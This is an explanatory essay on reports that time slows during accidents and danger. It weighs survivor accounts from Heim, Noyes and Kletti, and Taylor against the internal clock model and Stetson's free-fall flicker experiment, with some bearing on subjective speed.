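# Why time seems to slow down, and what it shows about subjective speed

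## What "time slowed down" can mean

People who live through a car crash, a fall or another sudden danger often say that time slowed down. A student whose steering gave out at 60 miles per hour recalled, "It seemed like five minutes before the car came to a stop", although only a few seconds had passed. Noyes and Kletti, who collected accounts of life-threatening danger in the 1970s, published the student's words, and *Welfare and Felt Duration* (Mogensen, 2025), a philosophical study of how long experiences seem, quotes them. Athletes and people on certain drugs describe similar moments. Researchers disagree about whether people perceive or think faster at these moments or only remember more afterwards. The answer bears on subjective speed, or how much experience a mind has per second of clock time, and therefore on the claim that a mind running on fast computer hardware would live through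 more time than a human does.

The student's sentence could mean at least five things. The episode may have felt long while it was happening. The student may have judged afterwards that it had been long. Time may have seemed to pass slowly, which is a claim about speed, not length. The student may have seen more detail in each second than usual, as a viewer does when a film runs in slow motion. Or the student's thoughts may have run so fast that the car seemed slow by comparison. Some of these could be true while others are false, and an experiment that tests one may reveal nothing about the others.

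### Duration and the passage of time

Felt duration is how long an experience seems while it is happening. Judged duration is a person's estimate of how much time passed, in seconds or by comparison with another interval. Mogensen distinguishes them with the example of someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes, during the pain and ever after, that it lasted five. The mistaken belief does not make the pain any less bad. Judged duration is easy to study because participants can name a number or press a button. Felt duration is not easy to study, and Mogensen complains that almost none of the published research on the psychology of time examines it separately.

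Psychologists come closest to it with the passage-of-time judgement, a rating of how fast or slowly time seems to go by. In *Passage of Time Judgments Are Not Duration Judgments*, Droit-Volet and Wearden (2016) tested whether these ratings follow judged duration in everyday life, so that an interval in which time drags also gets a long estimate. They gave 14 students and 13 people of around 70 smartphones that sounded an alert eight times a day for five weekdays. At each alert, participants estimated the length of three tones, each lasting between about a third of a second and 1.65 seconds. They then held a finger on the screen to produce tones of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds. Finally, they rated how time was passing "compared to the time of the clock", on a seven-point scale from much slower to much faster.

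Neither the estimates nor the productions had any detectable relation to the ratings. People did rate time as passing faster when they were happy and slower when they were sad. Droit-Volet and Wearden also ran 24 analyses to see whether mood, or how difficult or absorbing the current activity was, could predict performance on the timing tasks. One of the 24 was statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce.

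A weakness of this experiment is that the two answers covered different stretches of time. The rating was about whatever the person was doing when the phone sounded, and the estimates were about brief tones that came afterwards. Later studies mostly fixed this. In 2017, Droit-Volet, Trahanias and Maniadakis again found no relation for intervals of about 3 to 33 seconds, but they did find one for intervals of 2 to 8 minutes. Droit-Volet, Monceau and colleagues (2018), in *The explicit judgment of long durations of several minutes in everyday life*, had 59 people spend a day at home with their clocks put away and estimate intervals of 2 to 32 minutes. The passage-of-time rating was the best single predictor of these estimates. The faster time had seemed to go, the shorter people judged the interval to be.

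In *Judgment of duration and passage of time in prospective and retrospective conditions*, Martinelli and Droit-Volet (2022) asked 803 students both questions about a single viewing of a black-and-white pattern. Among students who saw it for 20 to 45 seconds, the link between the two judgements was too weak to distinguish from zero (a standardised coefficient of −0.079). Among those who saw it for 80 to 180 seconds, the coefficient was −0.19, which is statistically significant but still small. The two coefficients have the same sign and are not far apart, so a link that strengthens gradually fits them about as well as a sharp boundary at one minute.

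Some studies have found that judgements of duration and of the speed of time are related. In Bratzke and Hansen's *How does it feel?* (2023), people compared numbers with 45 as quickly as they could and then reflected on their own reaction times. Harder comparisons seemed to take longer, and time also seemed to pass more slowly during them, so the two judgements largely matched at this scale of fractions of a second. In *Cognitive effects on experienced duration and speed of time* (2024), people who overestimated the length of a memory task also tended to say that time had gone very slowly, though memory load and performance affected the two judgements differently. "Unrelated" is therefore too strong as a general description. It is safer to conclude that the two judgements can differ, and that one is a poor guide to the other when calm people time intervals of a few seconds, about the length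 of a car crash.

Judgments of how fast time passes can conflict with judgments of how long something lasts. Droit-Volet and Wearden describe an earlier experiment of Wearden's in which viewers said that time passed more quickly during an action film than during a relaxation video, yet judged the action film to have been slightly longer. Similarly, depressed patients often say that time drags, but a 2015 meta-analysis found that they judge the duration of stimuli about as well as other people.

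Some reports about the speed of time may describe an inference rather than a feeling. In an interview, *Time is all you've got* (Loveday and Sutton, 2012), Wearden said that the stories of "fast time" he and his colleagues had gathered all took the same form. Someone went to a club with friends, came out, saw on a watch that it was four o'clock and concluded that the time must have flown. "They didn't feel it passing quickly when they were having fun", Wearden said.

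He thinks slow time is different, since anyone stuck in a supermarket queue can feel time dragging in the moment, without necessarily misjudging how long the wait was. But an accident survivor who knows that the crash took three seconds, and who remembers a great deal of it, might also infer that time must have slowed down to fit so much in.

Time can also seem slow in different ways. *Time slows down during accidents* (Arstila, 2012) contrasts the boredom of waiting with the experience that accident survivors describe. Boredom builds up gradually, whereas the change in an accident is almost immediate. Bored people do not see things move in slow motion or report that their thoughts have sped up. Most research on passage-of-time judgements has dealt with ordinary moods and dull tasks, so it shows that the judgement is distinct from an estimate of duration but shows little about what happens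 in a crash.

### Estimates made with and without warning

In prospective timing, people know beforehand that someone will ask them how long an interval lasted. In retrospective timing, the question comes as a surprise afterwards. People who expect the question can attend to time as it passes, while those who don't must work back from what they remember. Each participant can give only one truly retrospective answer, because after the first surprise people expect the question again. Martinelli and Droit-Volet therefore needed 803 students for a task that took each of them a few minutes at most.

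The attention that students reported paying to time explained their answers better than whether they had been warned. Some of the students who had no warning paid attention to time anyway. The more attention students paid to time, the longer they judged the interval to be and the more slowly time seemed to pass.

A single neurological case suggests that one kind of timing can be impaired while the other stays normal. *Mapping the neural basis of the perception of "flow of time"* (2026) describes a patient with a haemorrhage in the left cingulate gyrus, a region on the inner surface of the brain's left half. The patient could count seconds at a normal pace but, when asked without warning how long ago a test or examination had taken place, consistently gave too short a time. The patient also had a mild impairment of memory for events, which may partly explain these short estimates.

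Accident reports are almost always retrospective. People in a skid don't expect to have to estimate how long it lasts, so a survivor's "five minutes" is at best a judgement reconstructed from memory, however vivid the feeling behind it.

### The internal clock model

The standard explanation of how people judge short durations is the internal clock model, in which the brain counts pulses and reads duration from the count. Researchers first developed it to explain how animals time intervals. Moskowitz, Olcaysoy Okten and Gooch (2017), in *Distortion in time perception as a result of concern about appearing biased*, set out its parts in order:

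1. A pacemaker emits pulses at a steady rate.
2. An attentional switch closes when the person attends to the duration of something, and while it is closed the pulses pass through.
3. An accumulator counts the pulses that get past the switch.
4. A reference memory holds the counts that went with durations the person has already learned, such as half a second.
5. A comparator checks the current count against the remembered one, and when the difference falls below a threshold the person judges that the interval has elapsed.

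Suppose that the pacemaker normally emits 10 pulses a second, so that "ten seconds" is stored in memory as 100 pulses. If the pacemaker speeds up by 25%, to 12.5 pulses a second, and the memory doesn't change, a 10-second tone yields 125 pulses, and the person estimates that it lasted 12.5 seconds. A person trying to produce a 10-second tone stops at 100 pulses, after only 8 seconds.

In a reproduction task, the person hears a tone and then makes another of the same length. If the clock is fast throughout, the person stores 125 pulses during the 10-second tone, counts to 125 again and stops after 10 seconds, so the error cancels. The error shows up only if the clock changes speed between hearing the tone and reproducing it.

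| Task | Normal clock | Clock 25% fast |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a 10-second tone | 10 s | 12.5 s |
| Produce a 10-second tone | 10 s | 8 s |
| Reproduce a 10-second tone, clock fast throughout | 10 s | 10 s |
| Reproduce a 10-second tone, clock fast only while listening | 10 s | 12.5 s |

In general, if the clock runs at *r* times its normal speed, a person estimates an interval of *T* seconds as *r* × *T*, and stops after *T* / *r* seconds when trying to produce *T*. A long estimate and a short production are two signs of the same change. A researcher who measures only reproduction, with the person in the same state throughout, would miss it. An accident resembles the last row of the table. If the clock runs fast during the crash and has returned to normal by the time the survivor thinks back, the stored count is too high relative to the memory the survivor uses to interpret it.

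In this model, arousal speeds up the pacemaker. Attention acts on the switch, which normally opens and closes as a person's attention to time varies. Suppose the switch usually lets through 90 of every 100 pulses, so that a person has learned to treat 90 pulses as ten seconds. If they watch the time closely and 99 get through, they will judge the same interval to last 11 seconds, although the pacemaker has not changed. We therefore can't tell from a long estimate alone whether arousal or attention was responsible.

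In Droit-Volet and Wearden's study, participants who gave longer estimates also produced shorter tones, roughly as the arithmetic requires. Estimates were about 0.64 milliseconds shorter for each extra millisecond in the tones produced. This pattern is weaker evidence for a pacemaker than it looks, because people whose idea of a second is too short would show it too. The average estimate for tones with a mean length of about one second also fell from roughly 1.3 seconds on Monday to 1.0 on Friday, while the tones people produced grew longer until Wednesday. Practice with the task seems a likelier cause than a pacemaker that kept slowing for days.

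The model also does not easily explain the size of the effect that survivors describe. According to Arstila, laboratory participants often overestimate durations by 10 to 50%, while a few seconds that seem like five minutes have been stretched about a hundredfold. If the clock ran 25% fast, a three-second crash would seem to last 3.75 seconds. Arstila does not take the hundredfold figure literally, but he reads it as a sign of an experience so altered that people have difficulty putting a number on it. He doubts that a faster clock could be the whole explanation.

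The model also does not settle how a fast clock should feel. Moskowitz and colleagues take it to make the outside world seem slower. *Time Distortions* (2021), a review of cases in which time seems to speed up or slow down, links a fast pacemaker with time that seems to pass faster. Droit-Volet and Wearden mention a similar account of depression, in which a slow clock would make time drag. Either view can be made to sound natural. A fast clock produces more pulses during each outside event, which could make the event seem long, but the count also climbs faster than usual, which could make time seem to pass quickly. Droit-Volet and Wearden conclude from their own results that the feeling of time passing does not depend on the count of pulses at all.

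According to *Physical Time Within Human Time* (2022), nobody has found the original internal clock in the brain, and "population clocks", in which the changing activity of many neurons together marks the time, are a likely alternative. The arithmetic above can still hold, since it requires only some internal quantity that grows with time and can grow faster or slower. The switch is a more serious problem for explaining accidents, because it closes when a person attends to duration, and a driver fighting for control of a car is presumably attending to other things. Wearden told Loveday and Sutton that people seem to measure the duration of events automatically, at least to some degree, in which case the clock would still play some part in a crash.

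### Four places where a change could occur

The remaining readings of "time slowed down" concern perception and thought. For perception, the central measure is temporal resolution, or how close together in time two events can be and still be perceived as separate. *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?* (Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman, 2007) explains that the visual brain combines whatever arrives within a short window, usually about 80 milliseconds, into a single impression. This is why, when a toy disc with a bird on one side and a branch on the other spins fast enough, the bird appears to sit on the branch. Researchers often measure temporal resolution by the flicker fusion threshold, the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady.

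Using a related method, Stetson and colleagues showed people a digit that alternated with its negative image, in which the lit and dark parts trade places, and raised the rate until the two merged into a uniform, unreadable field. In daylight the average threshold was a cycle of about 47 milliseconds. If danger slowed the world the way slow-motion film does, a frightened person should be able to read digits that alternate faster than that. For instance, someone whose vision took in 25% more snapshots per second should be able to read digits at a cycle of about 38 milliseconds.

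Whether to expect such an improvement depends on where in the mind the change takes place. Drawing on Arstila and other researchers, Buckley lists four candidates in *Slow time perception can be learned* (2014). In denser sensing, the senses record more in each second. In denser sampling, the senses deliver the same information as always, but the brain takes up more of it. In faster processing, the brain works more quickly through what it has taken up. In denser storage, memory keeps more of what happened.

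Denser sampling should most clearly raise temporal resolution, because finer resolution requires more snapshots per second. Denser sensing would seem to raise it too, but only if the brain can use the extra information. Stetson and colleagues argue that the limit on seeing flicker lies in the brain, not the eye, since cells in a cat's retina can follow a light that flickers about 100 times a second. If they are right, eyes that recorded more would not help anyone read the digits unless the brain's window also became shorter.

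"Faster processing" can mean that the visual brain speeds up or that only thinking does. If the visual brain speeds up, its temporal window should shrink and its temporal resolution should rise. On the faster-thought account, a person has more thoughts per second while seeing as before, and the world seems slow because their thinking has sped up relative to it. Arstila and the philosopher Ian Phillips both defend forms of this account, and Mogensen points out that it gives no reason to expect sharper temporal resolution.

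The memory-density account also predicts no change in resolution. On this account, an event seems long because the person stored more of it in memory, and the effect would appear only later, when they look back and judge how long the event lasted.

Stetson and colleagues found no gain in resolution among people who dropped 31 metres into a net, which counts against denser sampling and any general speeding-up of vision. The result doesn't distinguish faster thought from denser storage, since neither predicts a gain. Separating those two requires measuring how quickly people think or react during the event. Wearden described one such attempt to Loveday and Sutton. A train of clicks played before a tone makes the tone seem longer, and he and his colleagues reported in 2011 that clicks also shorten reaction times and let people take in slightly more from a briefly shown display. The effects were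 small, and nobody in those experiments was in danger, but the results suggest that judged duration and the speed of mental work can shift together.

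## Accounts by survivors of danger

Nobody can measure a driver's thoughts during a real crash, so what researchers know about emergencies comes mostly from survivors' later accounts, which have been collected since the 1890s. Researchers' findings differ on how often time seems to slow and what accompanies it, partly because they asked different people different questions.

### Who gave the accounts

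Albert Heim, a Swiss geologist, made the first collection of survivors' accounts. In 1871 he fell from a cliff while climbing the Säntis, in the Alps, and afterwards he asked other survivors about their accidents. He presented his findings to a section of the Swiss Alpine Club in February 1892 and published them that year in the club's yearbook. According to Martinovic's *Experiencing death to improve life* (2015), Heim compared his own fall with the accounts of more than 20 other people, mostly alpinists. *An Accident*, a passage by the neurologist Oliver Sacks, gives the number as thirty. Arstila reports that nearly 95% of Heim's climbers, which in a group this small is all but one or two, described a state that included quick thinking and greatly expanded time, but Martinovic applies the 95% to well-being and the absence of pain.

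Almost eighty years later Russell Noyes, a psychiatrist at the University of Iowa, came across Heim's article. He had been writing about the care of dying patients and had begun collecting descriptions of coming close to death. He and the psychologist Roy Kletti published an English translation in 1972. According to Martinovic, Noyes also gathered his own cases by writing to members of the American Alpine Club, investigating skydivers, and asking public health institutes for records of people who had nearly drowned. The letters filled 250 folders, and he used them to develop questionnaires about what survivors had perceived and felt. He and Kletti published results for 85 people in 1976 and for 101 in 1977.

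Near-death experiences are a separate category. People report them after periods of apparent unconsciousness, usually when their lives were in danger, and often describe a tunnel, a light or a sense of leaving the body. In *Subjective time distortion during near-death experiences*, Wittmann, Neumaier and colleagues (2017) analysed 196 accounts that people had submitted to an online archive. On the archive's questionnaire, people report whether time seemed to speed up or slow down by choosing one of three answers: no; time went faster or slower than usual; or everything seemed to happen at once, or time stopped or lost all meaning.

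The most recent collections come from Steve Taylor, a psychologist who once had a motorway crash that seemed to unfold in slow motion. *When Seconds Turn into Minutes* (Taylor, 2020) describes a pilot study and a larger one. For the pilot, 18 Americans who had seen an article on a popular psychology website or a post on social media sent him 22 accounts of accidents and emergencies, 14 of them on the road. For the larger study, he asked on social media, "Has anyone had an experience when time has slowed down drastically". Sixty people, mostly from the United States and Britain, sent 74 accounts. Forty were about accidents or other emergencies, 12 about meditation and similar states, seven about psychedelic drugs and seven about sport or games. In both studies, Taylor counted the themes that recurred in the accounts.

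| Collection | Accounts | How many reported slowed time |
|---|---|---|
| Heim, 1892 | More than 20, or thirty | Nearly 95%, on Arstila's reading |
| Noyes and Kletti, 1976 | 85 people | 75% |
| Noyes and Kletti, 1977 | 101 people | 72% |
| Wittmann and colleagues | 196 near-death reports | 4%; a further 61% reported timelessness |
| Taylor, pilot study | 22 accounts | All, because he collected only such cases |
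| Taylor, larger study | 74 accounts | All, for the same reason |

### How often time slowed, and for whom

Noyes and Kletti's surveys are the only ones in the table that give much evidence of how often time seems to slow in danger, because they include people for whom it did not. Arstila reports that in the 1976 survey, 80% of the 59 people who had expected to die said that time slowed, compared with 65% of the 26 who had not. In the 1977 survey, the figures were 78% of 59 and 63% of 42.

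The evidence that people who expect to die are more likely to report slowing is weaker than its appearance in two surveys suggests. In the 1976 survey, 47 of the 59 people who expected to die reported slowing, as did 17 of the 26 who did not. By a standard statistical test, chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one survey in six, and for the 1977 survey the figure is roughly one in ten. The same researchers gathered both samples during the same years, and each contains exactly 59 people who expected to die, so some of the same people may appear in both. Belief in imminent death probably makes slowing more likely, but a clear majority of those who did not expect to die reported it too.

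Noyes and Kletti thought that surprise mattered more. They argued that hospital patients with life-threatening illnesses do not report the speeded thoughts and altered attention that accident victims describe. Taylor takes them to mean that time does not slow for such patients either. Noyes had studied the dying before he studied accidents, so he knew both groups. Heim had observed that people can be completely paralysed in less surprising or less dangerous situations.

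The contrast between accidents and illness has exceptions. Wittmann and colleagues cite a study of a cardiac unit in which 18% of the patients who had near-death experiences reported an altered sense of time. One of Taylor's participants was in a waiting room, about to receive a breast cancer diagnosis that she had already guessed, when the people on the pavement outside and everything in the office seemed to slow down. Her case fits the idea that a sudden shock is enough to make time seem slower, but not the idea that the shock must be an immediate threat to life.

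People also describe time differently in near-death reports than in accident reports. Of the 196 people in the archive, 127 said their sense of time had changed, and 120 of those chose the answer that time stopped or lost all meaning. Only eight said it slowed down. *The Trigger of Falling from Heights*, a page on a website about near-death experiences, cites a 1980 survey by Kenneth Ring with a similar pattern, in which 6% of respondents said time seemed extended and 65% had no sense of time at all. Noyes and Kletti's subjects had been conscious throughout, whereas in an older near-death study that Arstila mentions, 40% of the subjects were in such bad condition that they were considered dead. Losing all sense of time is different from seeing a car spin in slow motion, so combining the two kinds of report would exaggerate the evidence for slowing.

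In near-death reports, danger made little difference to whether people described a change in time. The share was 66% among those whose lives had been at risk and 59% among the rest, though the second group contained only 27 people. Wittmann and colleagues drew their accounts from three periods, and the share who reported a change rose from 46% in 1998–2001 to 94% in 2010, then fell to 61% in 2017. In the 2010 group, 95% also said they had seen scenes from their past, and 94% scenes from the future. Rates this high on all three questions more likely reflect who filled in the form that year, or how, than a change in what people experience near death. Wittmann and colleagues attribute the variation to differences between the samples that they could not control.

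### Did most survivors think faster?

Secondary sources differ on how many of Noyes and Kletti's subjects reported faster thought. Taylor says around a third, while Arstila gives 68% for the 1976 survey and 61% for the 1977 one. Arstila's figures are more reliable because he reports each survey separately and gives its sample size. He also quotes Noyes and Kletti's remark that slowed events and speeded thoughts "were generally described together". That could hardly be true if three quarters of their subjects had reported slowed events but only a third had reported speeded thoughts.

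The "third" may come from another of Noyes's papers, *Depersonalization in Accident Victims and Psychiatric Patients*, written with Hoenk and colleagues in 1977. They found depersonalisation, a feeling of detachment from oneself, in nearly a third of the people who had been in life-threatening danger. This figure does not measure how many people thought faster.

Heim's account of his own fall describes fast thinking in the most detail. According to the translation on *The Trigger of Falling from Heights*, he worked out that he would live only if melted snow had collected at the foot of the cliff. He planned to put drops of spirits of vinegar on his tongue if he was conscious after the impact. He thought of throwing away his glasses so that splinters would not injure his eyes. He decided to call out to his companions that he was all right, so that they could recover from the shock and climb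 down to him safely. He also realised that he would miss his first university lecture, five days later. Then he saw his past life as if on a stage, and heard the thud as he landed.

Heim estimated that his fall lasted five to ten seconds. The translated account runs to more than 400 words and takes about three minutes to read aloud, but that doesn't mean he thought twenty or thirty times faster than usual. Anyone can grasp in an instant that a lecture will have to be cancelled, though it takes several seconds to say so. The length of the fall is also uncertain. Martinovic gives its height as 20 metres, which takes about two seconds in free fall, although Heim seems to have been thrown about on the rock before he dropped clear.

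English versions of Heim's account also differ. In Noyes and Kletti's translation, he says that what he felt in those five to ten seconds "could not be described in ten times that length of time", or 50 to 100 seconds. In the version that Taylor quotes from a later book, it could not be told in ten times as many minutes, or 50 to 100 minutes. Both describe how long the experience would take to tell, not how long the fall felt.

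### Calm, sound and action

In Taylor's studies, the most common theme after slowness was a good state of mind, above all an unexpected calm. He found it in 18 of the 22 accounts in his pilot study and in 61 of the 74 later ones. A woman who had fallen from a horse was "ultra calm" about the possibility of it landing on her. Arstila attributes slowed time to noradrenaline, a chemical messenger that the brain releases in large amounts under threat. Taylor objects that a fight-or-flight response should bring anxiety.

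Older accounts suggest that calm often follows fear. Noyes (1972), in *The Experience of Dying*, divided such episodes into phases. The first, resistance, includes recognition of the danger, fear, struggle and finally acceptance. Martinovic quotes an admiral who nearly drowned and felt "perfect tranquility" replace the earlier "tumultuous sensations". Noyes and colleagues thought anxiety was almost certainly a factor in depersonalisation among accident victims. If fear comes first and then gives way to calm, a survivor may remember mainly the calm, and Taylor's objection is much weaker.

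Alertness came up in 10 of the 22 pilot accounts and 39 of the 74. A soldier under mortar fire reported seeing shock waves and shrapnel as the shells exploded, which usually happened too fast to notice, but he added that perhaps he had never noticed before. The same doubt applies to many of these reports, since someone who looks harder will see more even if their vision is no faster. Noyes and colleagues found alertness more prominent among accident victims, while psychiatric patients with the same sense of detachment more often felt mentally clouded.

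Taylor counts 11 reports of muffled or vanishing sound in his text but 17 in his table, and considers the effect worth noting mainly because it is so odd. The woman on the horse heard muffled sound and saw another rider as a blur. A man under attack heard his boss shout as if from "a tape at quarter speed". But Arstila lists unusually sharp vision or hearing among the typical features. Both could happen if attention narrows to the threat, so that important things become clearer and everything else fades.

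One of Noyes and Kletti's subjects, who had narrowly escaped a collision with a train, described the engineer's face passing "like a movie run slowly so the frames progress with a jerky motion". Film looks jerky when it is shot at normal speed and then slowed down, whereas a camera that takes more pictures per second gives smooth slow motion. If this survivor saw what he described, his vision was not sampling the world more often and so giving him finer temporal resolution. This is a single remark, though, and his familiarity with films may have shaped it more than what he saw.

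Many survivors credit slowed time with saving them. Taylor found that people felt they had time to act in 15 of the 22 pilot accounts, and in 26 of the 74. Just before impact, one motorcyclist lifted his right leg over the seat so that the bike would shield both legs as it slid. A jet pilot in the Vietnam War, one of Noyes and Kletti's subjects, recalled taking more than a dozen actions in about three seconds when his nose wheel collapsed at launch. Wittmann and colleagues mention the neurophysiologist John Eccles, who saw a truck coming at his car and felt that he had time to engage the clutch, change gear and accelerate out of its way.

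These stories are better evidence of quick thinking than a survivor's estimate of how many minutes seemed to pass, because the pilot recovered the plane and Eccles got out of the way. But practised drivers change gear in about a second without time seeming to slow, and trained pilots rehearse emergencies so that they can react quickly too. Heim thought clearly but was thrown about so much that he could not move his hands to his glasses. The collections also contain only survivors' accounts. If other people thought just as quickly and died anyway, the link between slowed time and escape looks stronger than it is.

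### How far the seconds stretch

Taylor did not ask his participants how long the event had seemed, but some told him anyway. When they also gave the real time, dividing the apparent duration by the real one gives how many times longer the event seemed, by their account. For reports of only "a few seconds" or "minutes", the table uses assumed values of three seconds and two minutes.

| Event | Clock time, as reported | What it seemed like | Implied stretch |
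|---|---|---|---|
| Car skid | 10 to 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 2 to 3 times |
| Sprinter's 100 metres | 10 seconds | 60 seconds | 6 times |
| Taylor's own crash | A few seconds | At least 30 seconds | About 10 times |
| Fall from a horse | A few seconds | Minutes | About 40 times |
| Ice hockey play | 8 seconds | About 10 minutes | 75 times |
| Bicycle accident | Under half a second | About 40 seconds | More than 80 times |
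| The student's car, in Noyes and Kletti | A few seconds | 5 minutes | About 100 times |

The figures vary too widely for any one of them to represent the group. They are also skewed towards dramatic cases, because people are more likely to volunteer a number when it is astonishing. People also use "minutes" and "five minutes" loosely for any long wait.

How much time seemed to slow in the bicycle accident depends on the clock time, which is the rider's own estimate. Spray from a road-watering truck knocked her off her bicycle, and a gravel truck ran over her. She said that less than half a second passed between hitting the ground and feeling the tyres, but that it felt like about 40 seconds. In that time she pictured herself in a wheelchair at the local university's dances, reflected that her parents were always out of town when one of their children needed the emergency room, and predicted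 that her mother would fly back and have to share a hospital room with her father.

Nobody timed the half second, and a person lying in front of a truck would have trouble estimating it accurately. If the real gap was two seconds, the stretch was 20 times, not 80. Her figure of 40 seconds may not be a direct impression either. The thoughts she lists take about 45 seconds to say aloud, so she may have judged how long they would normally last. On the faster-thought account, this judgment would be why the moment felt long, whereas on the memory-density account she would be inferring its length from a detailed memory. Taylor thinks memory cannot explain so many thoughts in so little time, but his argument requires the half second to be roughly right and the thoughts to have occurred before the impact, and her account is the only evidence for either.

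Only one of these reports involves looking at a clock during the experience. A man on LSD watched the hundredths of a second on his phone's stopwatch and said they moved as slowly as seconds usually do.

### How much the accounts can show

How researchers collected these accounts limits what can be concluded from them. Taylor's notice named the effect he was looking for and gave accidents, meditation and psychedelics as examples. Of the 74 accounts he received, 59 fell into those three categories. His figures therefore don't measure how often time slows in an accident, and the ranking of triggers may partly reflect the wording of the notice. In the near-death archive, 61% of people chose the answer that time stopped or lost all meaning. The form supplied that answer, and Wittmann and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the result.

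Everyone in Taylor's studies had experienced slowed time. He can count how many of them were calm, but he cannot tell whether calm goes with slowed time or whether most people in crashes are calm. Noyes and Kletti's samples also included people who had not experienced slowing, roughly a quarter of each. To learn whether slowed time helps, a researcher would need to compare how quickly people in the two groups thought and acted.

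Delay is another problem with these accounts. Heim published his 21 years after his fall, and the interval varies widely in the near-death archive. Wittmann and colleagues had no independent way to check any of the archive's stories. Slightly more than half of the people in it also said they had seen future events, including one who predicted the end of the world as we know it from 2020. Their reports about time may be sincere but still inaccurate.

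Taylor later asked people whether the slowing had been real. In Scientific American's *Why Time ‘Slows’ When You’re in Danger*, he describes an unpublished poll on 280 such experiences. Of the participants, 87% believed the experience was real and happened at the time, fewer than 3% thought it an illusion, and 10% were undecided. This is good evidence of how convincing the memory is, but it can't show when the slowness arose. Someone whose sense of length came from a rich memory would also remember the event as having felt long, and would give the same answer. Taylor also says there that around 85% of people have had at least one such experience, but he does not say how he sampled them, so the figure can't be taken as a rate for the general population.

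The collections establish that these reports are common among people who have been in sudden danger, and that they have changed little in more than a century. Heim's climbers described fast thought, calm and expanded time in 1892, before public film screenings began, so they could not have borrowed the idea from slow-motion scenes. He claimed that the state was much the same whether a person fell from a cliff or a scaffold or was run over by a wagon, and whatever their education, according to a post on Patheos, a website about religion. Noyes and Kletti knew Heim's article well, so their questionnaires may have steered respondents towards his list. Taylor's participants, however, wrote in their own words, and his notice did not mention calm, quick thinking or muffled sound. Their letters described those features anyway, though most of them had no reason to know what Heim had found.

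## Experiments in free fall

The accounts Noyes and Kletti collected cannot settle whether people in danger can see faster changes than usual, because nobody tested the subjects' eyesight while their cars were skidding. Stetson and colleagues tested this by dropping volunteers from a tower at a Dallas amusement park and asking them to read a flickering display as they fell. If danger slowed time as slow-motion film does, the volunteers should have been able to read digits that alternated too fast for them to read on the ground.

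### The drop

Participants wore the display on the forearm like a wristwatch. It had two small panels of lights, each showing a digit that alternated with its negative image until, at a fast enough rate, the two merged. The procedure had four steps:

1. On the ground, each person tried to read pairs of digits that appeared for about two seconds. After every correct reading, the experimenters changed the digits and shortened the cycle by 6 milliseconds. They stopped when the person had failed three times in a row and took that cycle length as the person's threshold.
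2. They set the display to a cycle 6 milliseconds shorter than the threshold, which should have made it unreadable.
3. They winched the person up to 46 metres in a harness and let go. The person fell backwards for 31 metres, which took 2.49 seconds, and landed in a net. An experimenter on the platform watched for closed eyes.
4. In the net, the person named both digits, guessing if necessary. Two correct digits scored 100%, one scored 50% and none scored 0%.

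The average threshold was 47.4 milliseconds for the 13 people who took the test by day and 33.4 milliseconds for the seven who took it at night, presumably because the lights stood out better in the dark. Stetson and colleagues excluded one woman who kept her eyes shut for the whole fall, and everyone else had their eyes open for at least part of it.

Control participants went through the same sequence without falling. Participants who fell sometimes jolted the device as they hit the net, and movement can make the digits slightly easier to read by separating one image from the next, so the experimenters also gave the controls' wrists a small jerk.

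Seven of the participants judged how long the fall lasted. After watching someone else drop, but before their own turn, they imagined falling themselves, starting a stopwatch at the release and stopping it at the landing. After their real fall, they timed it the same way from memory.

### What happened to time and to vision

The remembered fall averaged 2.96 seconds on the stopwatch and the imagined one 2.17 seconds, a difference of 36%. The evidence is thin, because it comes from seven people and the p-value was below 0.03 on a one-tailed test, which counts only a change in the expected direction. A two-tailed test, which counts a change in either direction, would double the p-value to as much as 0.06, slightly above the usual limit of 0.05.

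Stetson and colleagues then calculated how well people should have read the digits if their vision had sped up by the same 36%. They used the readings before the jump to draw a curve relating accuracy to the speed of the flicker, then shifted it by 36%. The shifted curve predicted that people would get 79% of the digits right during the fall. They got far fewer right, and the probability of such a shortfall by chance was less than two in a million.

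They also read no better in the air than the controls did on the ground. Stetson and colleagues give two p-values for this comparison, 0.86 beneath their chart and 0.98 in the text. These values cannot both come from the same test, but both are far too high to suggest a difference.

Both groups scored above the 10% expected from guessing, even though the display was supposed to be unreadable. Stetson and colleagues suggest that practice or movement of the device had helped people read it. This makes the test less clean, but it affected people both in the air and on the ground.

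### How small a change the test could have caught

The result is strong evidence against a 36% gain in temporal resolution and weaker evidence against a smaller one. Stetson and colleagues do not say how small a gain their display would have revealed, but their average thresholds allow a rough estimate.

If vision speeds up by 36%, the shortest readable cycle, or threshold, shrinks to its usual length divided by 1.36. The average threshold then falls from 47.4 to 34.9 milliseconds by day, below the display's 41.4, and from 33.4 to 24.6 milliseconds at night, below the display's 27.4. A person can read the display only when the speed-up factor exceeds the ratio of their usual threshold to the display's cycle.

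| | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Average threshold on the ground | 47.4 ms | 33.4 ms |
| Cycle of the display during the fall | 41.4 ms | 27.4 ms |
| Threshold if vision sped up by 36% | 34.9 ms | 24.6 ms |
| Smallest speed-up that makes the display readable | About 14% | About 22% |

On these figures, the experiment would not have detected a 10% speed-up in either group, or a 20% speed-up at night. The night-time test was less sensitive because 6 milliseconds is a larger share of a shorter cycle. It was less sensitive still for people with unusually good vision. For someone with a night-time threshold of 24.4 milliseconds, 9 below the average, the speed-up would have had to be about 33% to be detected.

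Even 14% and 22% may be too low. Each person's threshold was a cycle they had already failed to read, so the shortest cycle they could read may have been up to 6 milliseconds longer. In that case, the smallest detectable speed-up would be about 29% by day and 44% at night. However, people on the ground read some digits when the display ran faster than their threshold, which suggests that their real limits were not so slow. Stetson and colleagues avoided part of this problem by basing their prediction on the whole accuracy curve rather than the threshold alone.

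The scoring was also coarse. About 20 people each read two digits once, for a total of about 40 digits. An accuracy of 79% would be about 32 correct digits, and guessing would yield about four. A gain of ten percentage points would be four more correct digits, too few to distinguish from luck.

Distraction may also have hidden a small improvement. By the end of the drop people were falling at nearly 90 kilometres an hour and had good reason to look away from their wrists. If fear sharpened their vision a little but also distracted them, the two effects could have cancelled out.

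### Did time slow down for the people who fell?

The participants knew that they were about to fall and that a net would catch them. Buckley objects that such a drop may be frightening but is "neither surprising nor life threatening". Arstila adds that all seven people who judged the duration had already watched somebody else fall. Noyes and Kletti thought that surprise mattered more than the expectation of death, so the drop may have lacked the main cause of time seeming to slow down.

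Asking the participants whether time had slowed down would have helped to answer this objection, but Arstila notes that Stetson and colleagues do not report doing so. They report only that people said the fall had "seemed to take a very long time", and a fall can seem long without looking like slow motion. They also report no measure of how frightened anyone was.

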